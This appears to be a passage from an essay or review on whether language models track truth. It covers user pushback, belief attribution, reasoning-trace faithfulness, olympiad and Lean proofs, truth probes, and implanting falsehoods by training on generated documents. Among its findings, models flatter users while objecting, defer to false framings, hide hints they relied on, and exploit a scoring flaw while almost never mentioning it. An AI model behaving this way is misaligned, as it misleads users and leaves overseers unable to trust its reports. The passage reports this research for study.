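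The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes that they think no competent person would make, but they did not give people the test. The assumption is plausible for the rhyme, but less so for the psychological biases, where the models judged posts from an online forum and behavioural scientists supplied the right answers. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in an unfamiliar story.

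In another test, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then had to classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in 32% of cases, compared with 1.5% for o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1, which both produce reasoning traces. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, as many as any other model. It could have been applying the same mistaken idea throughout.

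A model could reproduce the definition of a sonnet, which appears in many documents, without being able to recognise a sonnet. *PotARCin* (2026) avoids this problem by using ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The models first had to write the rule as a program, which can be run to check whether it is correct. Even when the program was correct, the models frequently contradicted it in their answers to other questions about the same puzzle. Since the rule was specific to the puzzle and the program was correct, neither a memorised definition nor a consistent misunderstanding explains these errors.

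### Replies to users' false statements

Sometimes a model can recognise a falsehood but doesn't mention it unless asked. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a test of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,685 false statements in five languages. Each false statement was used in several different requests. In one condition, the user asked whether it was true. In the others, a student asked for search terms or study materials about it, or a professor asked for academic papers on it.

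Most of the models objected less often when the user wanted materials than when the user asked whether the statement was true, although two versions of Qwen 3.5 showed little difference. Overall, the models objected in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors. They also objected less to a statement the user attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend.

When you don't know the answer, you can reasonably trust a textbook more than a friend. But if a model can tell that a statement is false when asked directly, the supposed source should make no difference. If it defers to a textbook anyway, it is relying on a cue that usually accompanies truth but here accompanies a false statement.

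Even when the models objected, they often did so indirectly. In most conditions, fewer than half of the replies with an objection contained an explicit statement that the user was wrong. Of all the replies to students and professors, 29.4% mixed objections with praise or agreement, as did 60.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a reply might call a false claim insightful and then add that some scholars consider it an oversimplification. In a study with 300 people, objections could fail to correct false beliefs because of this ambiguity. A model may therefore represent a statement as false and still leave the user believing it.

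The test doesn't compare the models with people given the same requests. A librarian might simply look for papers on a dubious claim if a professor asked for them, and we wouldn't conclude that the librarian had no regard for truth. Still, the models' objections changed between conditions, which shows that they depend on the kind of request as well as on the facts.

### Telling belief from fact

Correcting a false statement can also be the wrong response. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Do I believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon?" The answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief. Changing the statement from a true one to a false one should not change the answer.

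For *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun and colleagues built KaBLE, a set of such questions that also covers what other people believe and what one person knows of another's knowledge. Models were less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false. This seems to count against the models meeting Davidson's demand for a concept of error.

The failure could mean that the models cannot make the distinction, or that they answered a different question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested ten open models on 500 true and 500 false statements, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the difference was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. The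 models seem to have been more likely to accept that a user doubted a statement when it was false.

The user's stated confidence made little difference to accuracy until it reached 100%. For the five largest models, accuracy on false statements was at least 73%, and usually above 90%, when the user claimed 0% to 80% confidence. At 100%, accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true statements hardly changed. Nguyen and Salim also changed the order of the answer options, and accuracy did not collapse under any order, so a preference for the first option cannot explain the results.

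They then examined the reasoning traces. In traces where the model mainly checked whether the statement was true, it correctly acknowledged only 25.1% of the false beliefs, compared with 75.8% in other traces. To test whether the checking caused the errors, they told the models not to check facts. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. When they told the models that they must check facts, it fell to 37.2%.

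A single instruction cannot give a model a distinction it lacks, so most of the failures probably came from answering the wrong question. Even with the instruction, the models failed to acknowledge about a fifth of the false beliefs. All ten were open models, which may differ from the leading commercial ones. Irrelevant wording can also shift people's answers, but few adults would probably deny that someone believes what he has just said he believes.

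The models made these errors because they responded to whether the statement was true when they should have responded to what the user had said, so the errors are not a sign of indifference to truth. In a test that measured only whether the models corrected false statements, the same habit would have counted in their favour.

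## Right answers from invalid or unused reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, although the correct answer is 1/3. Another pupil copies 1/4 from a friend and then writes out a correct derivation, dividing the top and bottom by 16. Her working contains no mistake, but it did not produce her answer, and it doesn't mention that she copied from her friend.

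The reasoning traces of language models can have the same faults. A trace may contain a mistake although the answer is right, it may be sound without having produced the answer, or it may omit what did produce the answer. Writers often call all of these "unfaithful reasoning", but each fault requires different evidence. A grader can find a mistake by reading the trace. An experimenter has to change the trace to learn whether it produced the answer, and has to change an influence to learn whether the trace omits it.

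### Graded proofs in competition mathematics

Most mathematics tests for models check only the final answer. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) had experts grade complete solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for proofs. Eleven models attempted each problem four times. The best, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 of 42 points (30%), and seven scored below 5%. At the time, leading models already matched top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number.

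The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They often made the mistake of checking a few small cases and asserting that the pattern always holds. This is risky even when many cases fit the pattern. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 41 × 41.

USAMO problems are also harder than those in most numerical competitions, so the low scores don't show that the models' correct numerical answers came from bad reasoning. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by having experienced competitors grade the proofs in solutions that reached the correct numerical or similar final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar accuracy on final answers alone, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

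Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements happened because one judge missed a mistake, so the true share of invalid proofs may be somewhat higher than the share the judges found.

Small models seem to do much worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) rated the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers as flawed in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These figures depend on the scoring threshold, and longer reasoning traces offer more opportunities for error.

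An invalid proof can still come from a truth-sensitive method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids several shortcuts, including extrapolating from small cases and guessing an answer and only checking that it fits. A strict grader would reject a proof that used either of these. But someone who guesses that 7 solves an equation and confirms it by substitution would have rejected 6, so her answer depends on the equation, even if she has not shown that there are no other solutions. If she had extrapolated from small cases instead, she would have given the same answer even if the pattern broke later.

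### Proof scores in 2026

The best models now write valid proofs for most olympiad problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that official graders at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gave a Gemini system 35 of 42 points in 2025. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of openly released models that received 30 points from the official graders in 2026, one more than a gold medal required. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completely solved all six problems that year, based on another model's audits, which three past IMO medallists reviewed.

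Bad reasoning therefore can't explain most of the success these models have had in olympiads. They are less reliable when asked to prove something false. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test asks models to prove theorems from recent research papers that have been altered to make them false. Nobody has to grade the proofs, because every proof of a false statement contains a mistake. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. Some of the failures probably happened because the models deferred to the user, who presented the statement as provable, but they still wrote an argument for it.

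Proofs can also look more complete than they are. In *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), half of the 100 problems require the model to construct an object, such as a colouring or a tiling, which a program then checks. When a highly graded proof came with an object that failed the check, the proof often had a gap, such as asserting that a suitable object existed without specifying it.

The graders in that study were language models, as in much of this research, because experts are slow and expensive. Model graders can share each other's mistakes. Model judges selected the proofs for Moshkov and colleagues' system and estimated its IMO score at about 32 points, as did a separate jury of models. Both gave too much credit to the same two proofs, which earned one point each from the official graders. Models may also be poor judges of their own work. In Dekoninck and colleagues' experiment,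 o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of other models' proofs.

A correct final answer may make a flawed argument harder to detect. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a classifier that used a model's internal activity to tell valid solutions from invalid ones. It was about 89% accurate when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong, but below 50% when the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong. The paper concludes that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning. But the classifier was trained only on cases where the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong, so it may have learned to detect right answers rather than valid reasoning.

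### What a Lean-checked proof certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, and its kernel, a small core program, checks each step. Someone still has to make sure that the file proves the right theorem without cheating. The grader for *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, rejects any file that contains "sorry", a Lean keyword that lets an author leave out a proof. It also rejects files that add axioms, since an author could otherwise assume the conclusion. The grader compares the theorem with a reference version, and a second, independent checker must also accept the proof. Yes-or-no problems earn no credit for the answer alone, because a guess would be right half the time.

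A formal theorem is most likely to differ from the original question when a model writes both the theorem and the proof, because the model could write an easier theorem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that 98% to 99% of GPT-5's translations of logic problems compiled in Lean under the main methods, but a translation can compile and still misstate the problem. To guard against this, *Magenta* (2026), a system that competed on the 2026 IMO problems, added a judge that compared each formal proof with the solution in ordinary language and rejected the solution if part of the argument was missing from the formal version. The judge's verdict is less certain than the kernel's.

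A Lean check also does not show how the model found the proof. The model might have understood the problem, recalled a published proof or tried thousands of variations until one passed. Even a program that typed random characters would eventually produce a valid proof of any provable theorem, and that proof would still establish the theorem, because a proof's validity does not depend on where it came from. A model that submits only what Lean accepts may be unreliable by itself, but the model and Lean together have corrective control in Reynolds's sense, at least over the validity of the proofs.

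This control is not yet available for most research mathematics. MathArena also asked models for Lean proofs of 41 theorems from recent papers, and the best models proved 17.1% of them. Such proofs can require thousands of lines of code, so a model that can give an argument informally may still fail to formalise it.

### Training on the wrong traces

For most traces, no program can check whether the steps are valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, a study from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, used mazes to get around this. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, the models wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

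f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) estimates the number of steps left to the goal by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. The trace lists the cells in the order in which A* considers them, so a program can replay it and detect any illegal step, such as exploring a wall.

The researchers trained one model on correct traces, another on swapped traces, and a third on paths alone. In the swapped data, each maze and its correct path were paired with the A* search of a different maze. The researchers then trained the first two models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind used in training.

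| Traces in training | Right paths | Valid traces among right paths | Right paths after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | No traces | Not tested | Not tested |
| Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |

The swapped traces helped as much as the correct ones, although they had nothing to do with the maze. The model trained on them can't have found its paths by luck, since mazes of this kind have only one direct route from start to goal. It must have used the positions of the walls, but in a way the trace does not show. It did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of maze. It solved 11.7% of one cave-like kind and 0.2% of another, while the model trained on correct traces solved none of either.

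It is not clear why irrelevant text should help. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. Another possibility is that writing more tokens gives the network more computation before it starts writing the path.

The experiment shows that a trace can improve answers without describing how the model finds them, but it doesn't show that models trained on correct traces ignore the content of those traces. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. The initial fall suggests that the content of correct traces helped somewhat. It's unclear how far the results extend to commercial models, which are much larger and write their traces in ordinary language.

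Models trained on correct traces also sometimes reached the correct path through an invalid search. In a test with longer searches than in training, only 51.8% of the correct paths came with a valid trace. For a model trained on cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A reward based only on the solution does not penalize invalid traces.

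### Answers that settle before the model writes them

A trace might also fail to produce the answer because the model had already settled on one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, looked for this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one task, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, in a five-line response with the verdict at the end. At each token, they calculated

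δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model would give to a "yes" or "no" verdict if it continued from that point. They counted the model as committed once one answer had a probability of at least 88% relative to the other and kept its lead until the verdict appeared.

The model committed to its verdict about 17 tokens before stating it, which it did after 43 tokens on average. The trace may still have been useful, because the model had already written about 26 tokens when it committed, and these may have included the calculation. Similarly, a person who has worked out that the sum is 17 knows that it is odd before she finishes her sentence.

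In another task, the model had to say which of two sums was larger. Its verdict appeared after about 37 tokens, but it had committed to that verdict 31 tokens earlier, usually before it could have written out the sums. It was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 100% on the first task. Committing early may have caused some of the errors, but the tasks also differed in other ways. In eight cases, the model committed to a wrong answer. The measure therefore indicates which answer the model will give but does not show whether that answer is true, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it proves the written reasoning unfaithful.

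A more direct test is to edit the reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how earlier researchers cut Claude models' traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may not be using that step, or it may have detected the mistake and disregarded it, which would be a sign of good reasoning.

### Hints that traces do not mention

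In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints they use. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. In one version, the user attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and in another, the answer appeared in the file's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted option when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace, and corrected for answers that would have changed anyway.

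Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a scoring flaw rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

How often models acknowledge hints depends on the kind of model and hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. A study cited in *Lie to Me* found that, on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

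If this difference is general, traces are least informative about hints when the answer is right. But the difference may simply arise because a misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model something to discuss, while a helpful hint agrees with an answer it might have reached anyway. A fair comparison would include only puzzles that the model fails without the hint.

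Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a plausible argument each time. Something other than the rivers' lengths, perhaps a preference for "yes", must have influenced at least one of the answers. Traces that describe an absent X-ray similarly leave out the real source of the answer.

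### How people misreport their reasons

People also give false explanations of their own judgments. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment that asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but almost four times as many people chose the one on the far right as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases infer the causes of their judgments from general ideas about why people choose things, rather than observing those causes.

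In the choice-blindness experiments, people explained choices they had not made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, so those features could not have been the reason for their choice.

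People gave these explanations after making the judgment, whereas a model writes its trace before the answer and can use it to reach that answer. A closer human comparison would be someone working on paper or thinking aloud. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while working on a task than when they explain them afterwards. The human experiments therefore show that a sincere and fluent explanation can be false, but they don't show that people misreport their reasons as often as models do.

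People can also give false explanations of a very accurate process. To catch a ball, fielders run so that the angle of their gaze changes in a particular way. When Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (2010) asked people who had just caught a ball how this angle had changed, some confidently chose answers that, if true, would have meant they missed it. Their explanations were worthless as evidence of how they caught the ball, but they would still have run somewhere else if it had been flying somewhere else.

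The same holds for the model trained on swapped traces. Its trace was about the wrong maze, but its path changed correctly when the maze did. A false or unused trace is therefore a good reason not to rely on the trace as an account of how a model reached its answer, but it does not show that the process behind the answer did not depend on the facts. Even in the hint experiments, the evidence of insensitivity is that the model's answer changed when only the hint did. The answer would have been just as insensitive to the truth if the model had stated that it followed the hint.

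## Whether models represent truth internally

A reasoning trace is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but researchers can also examine the network's internal activity to see whether it separates true statements from false ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that it does.

### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, which it computes from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. The list for the last token can carry information about the whole statement, so researchers usually record that one. They build a truth probe as follows:

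1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France".
2. They run the model on each statement and record the list of numbers h for the last token at one layer.
3. They find a list of weights w such that the score w · h (each number times its weight, added up) is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity.
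4. They apply the same weights to new topics, negated statements or answers to questions.

The model stays the same throughout, and the probe receives only the numbers, not the text. The simplest way to find w is to subtract the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, x and y. x is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. y is positive if the city and the country usually go together, even if the sentence contains "not". The table compares a probe trained only on the two affirmative statements with one trained on all four. A positive score means the probe classifies the statement as true.

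| Statement | Activity (x, y) | Affirmative-only probe, 2x + 4y | Probe trained on all four, 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The affirmative-only probe separates its training statements perfectly but gets both negations wrong, because it mostly follows y. A researcher who tested only this probe might conclude that the model does not represent truth, although x represents it perfectly. If the values of y were 0.5 and −0.5, the same training method would give 2x + y, which is right about all four statements.

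Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) built such a probe without any labels, by looking for a truth direction that gave consistent values to the opposite answers to a question. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network as a probe. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) argued that a simple weighted sum is enough. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes two directions much like those in the example, one that separates true from false statements in general and one that reverses when a statement is negated.

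Studies usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether probes with thousands of weights could find a pattern even in a model that had learned nothing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random parameters and trained four kinds of probe on its activity. On new statements about animals, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four when the model had its real parameters. The probes on the real model were therefore detecting something it had learned.

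### Four standards for a representation of truth

It is a further question whether what the model has learned is a representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the state should be mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
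- Coherence: the readings should fit together, so that a statement and its negation get opposite values and rephrasing makes no difference.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work across subjects.
- Use: the model should use the state, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output.

Each standard is a matter of degree. They concern internal states because the usual ways of measuring beliefs from behaviour don't work well on a language model. We can learn whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a model can't receive the dollar, and the prospect of getting it may not affect the model's choice.

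### Accuracy and the company that truth keeps

Truth probes are very accurate on simple facts. But to train and test a probe, researchers need statements whose truth is settled, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nearly all the true ones are also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected any of these properties would score as well as one that detected truth.

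True statements tend to be more likely as text, but role-play can separate what a model says from what it would normally treat as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin. They then used a probe to measure the model's activity on false statements that the characters would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled the probe so that, on average, false statements scored 0 and true ones scored 1.

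After training on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but the period beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the probe's scale. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended them only 14.2% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with training that makes a model behave badly in general. After that training, falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false statements on a range of subjects 56% of the time. In these two cases, the model defended its statements more often when the rise on the probe's scale was larger. A more thorough kind of character training fits this pattern less well, since the model defended 62.3% of the period beliefs although they had risen by only 0.124.

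Sturgeon and colleagues argue that their kind of probe generalises well, but they acknowledge that it may track how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear. One of their results gives some reason to suspect this. The period beliefs scored 0.43 after the role-play training, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, although they are as false as the statements that average 0. Claims that the aether exists appear in many old books, so a probe that partly tracked likelihood would give such claims intermediate scores. The model may also have been less sure that they were false.

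Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on questions where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains several wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- *A character's belief.* The instructions give the model a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
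- *Obedience.* The model has to calculate 7 + 6 and answer in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, but a new probe, trained by Von Klinski and colleagues, passed them all. Its training data consisted of elementary facts, including examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction. The new probe has the same simple form as the others, so the earlier ones probably failed because of their training examples, not because the models lacked suitable activity. Passing the three tests doesn't rule out that the probe tracks a fourth property, one nobody has thought of, instead of truth.

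Many of the eight also failed when the models played characters such as a flat-earther and the probe had to compare true and false answers under the same instructions. This seems to conflict with the small effect that Sturgeon and colleagues found, but they placed the false statements in the user's message, whereas von Klinski and colleagues used the models' own answers.

### Coherence

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's early probes fell from over 80% accuracy on common facts to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They blamed the probes, but Bao and colleagues later argued that the difference lies mainly in the models.

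Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more coherently, although the study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level.

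The result also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on such statements, but between layers 4 and 10 they were nearly always wrong on negated ones, with an AUROC close to 0, like the affirmative-only probe in the example. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both. A study that examined only one layer could therefore reach either conclusion about the same model.

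Bao and colleagues also tested compound statements on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on single statements worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though on three of the topics they did clearly better with "and". To judge such a sentence, the model has to combine the truth of its parts, so a probe that only detected familiar phrases would probably have done worse.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth representations deteriorated under superficial changes to a statement's presentation that preserved its meaning, even when the model usually answered correctly in a standard test. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a probe should not classify sentences that are neither true nor false. A probe that labels "Please close the door" as true is responding to something other than truth.

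Coherence alone would not be enough to show that a model represents truth. Herrmann and Levinstein think Burns's method, which searched for consistency without using labels, proved fragile because it could find a direction for some other consistent property.

### Uniformity across subjects

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work the model had to do to tell whether a statement was true. Probes trained on simple statements about cities worked for statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which the model can judge by checking two facts. They did much worse when the list contained five cities and the model had to count.

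Training on a harder task did not solve the problem. A probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists. One trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but in a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, scored below 0.65 on sums with three. All the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters. The probes used only the last token, so the models may have represented the truth of harder statements elsewhere or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

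Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found more uniformity across subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five subjects (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But such probes performed close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on what they call sycophantic lying, where the model first answered a science question and then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

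The probes' failure there has two possible explanations. The model may still have represented its first answer as true, in which case the probes missed a lie. Or the model may have given weight to the user's doctorate in mathematics, since people with one are often right about the subject, in which case there may have been no internal falsehood to detect. Ying and colleagues found that the probes transferred better to these cases in base models than in post-trained ones, so post-training seems to have changed how models represent such answers.

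A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them, including the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some truth directions that apply broadly and others that apply only to one subject. But the combined probe's success does not by itself show that a general direction exists. Suppose a model had only two narrow representations of truth, x and y, where x indicated truth for statements about cities and was 0 for sums, and y did the reverse. A probe that computed x + y would work for both subjects.

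Herrmann and Levinstein consider uniformity partly a practical requirement. A model that represented truth differently in every subject might still track it well. But researchers could not use a probe trained on geography to find out what the model represents as true about economics, where they may not know the answers.

### Implanted falsehoods

Researchers can also change what a model has learned and see whether the probe's readings change. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. The falsehoods ranged from the plausible, such as an invented news event, to the absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The most successful method was to train the model on 40,000 generated documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the falsehood as true.

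A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F repeated the falsehood and used that temperature in code it wrote for a smart oven. For most of the falsehoods, the trained model also maintained its claim when another model argued against it or when the prompt warned that the model had been trained on something false.

Slocum and colleagues then applied a standard truth probe trained on general knowledge. For all but the most absurd falsehoods, it mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. It did the same when they used a persuasive prompt instead of retraining the model, although prompted models often stopped asserting the claim when challenged. The probe therefore did not distinguish a claim the model accepted for one conversation from one it would keep asserting when challenged.

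For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. These adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

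The adversarial probes may have detected a trace of how the documents were written, rather than the model's knowledge of which claims were false. The documents about falsehoods contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes partly detected how normal a statement seemed. The implanted truths helped to control for this, since a probe that detected only artificial documents would have called those truths false as well.

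In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) obtained a similar result with four copies of Qwen3-32B. They trained each copy on documents that attributed a different main motive to people who use AI, such as helping others or exploiting them. They also fitted a truth direction in the original model, using statements about cities and translations. In each copy, this direction scored the account that the copy was trained on as truer than the other three. At most one of the four accounts can be right about the main motive, so at least three copies represented a false account as the truest.

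In both studies, the training documents changed while the relevant facts stayed the same, and the model's internal state changed with the documents. We should expect this if a probe detects something like belief, since a person who reads 40,000 consistent falsehoods may believe them too. It also means that the reliability of an internal "true" depends on the sources behind it, though not entirely. The absurd falsehoods were the hardest to implant securely, as Queloz's argument from coherence would suggest, because they contradicted so much else that the model had learned. One model used the false law of gravity in physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

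### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe may detect activity that does not affect the model's answers, just as the pitch of an engine reveals how fast it is turning but does not control its speed.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. A model might give a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe favoured "no". Some researchers had interpreted such cases as lying, but on two of the paper's three question sets, the model and the probe rarely contradicted each other with high confidence. In most disagreements, at least one of them had low confidence.

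They also found that the model and the probe each got some questions right that the other got wrong. On science exam questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe's were 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two was 90.5%. The probe therefore picked up some information that the model's answers didn't reflect, and missed some that they did. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples. After further training on such examples, GPT2-XL did better than its probe on two of the three sets.

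To test whether a model uses an internal representation, an experimenter has to change the activity and observe the output. With grammar, the expected effect is simple. A model should predict "are" after the word "People", and "is" if we change its internal marking of the word from plural to singular. Truth is harder to test because the right effect depends on what the model is doing. Someone who wants to deceive you also needs true beliefs, but changing them would affect her statements differently from an honest person's. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using questions in which a belief guides a choice. If we shift the activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

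Marks and Tegmark shifted activity along their truth direction while a model judged statements, and could make it label false statements as true and true ones as false. This shows that the model used the activity when the task was to judge truth, but leaves open whether it does so when writing an ordinary answer. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that by shifting activity while models answered TruthfulQA questions, which raised one model's rate of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

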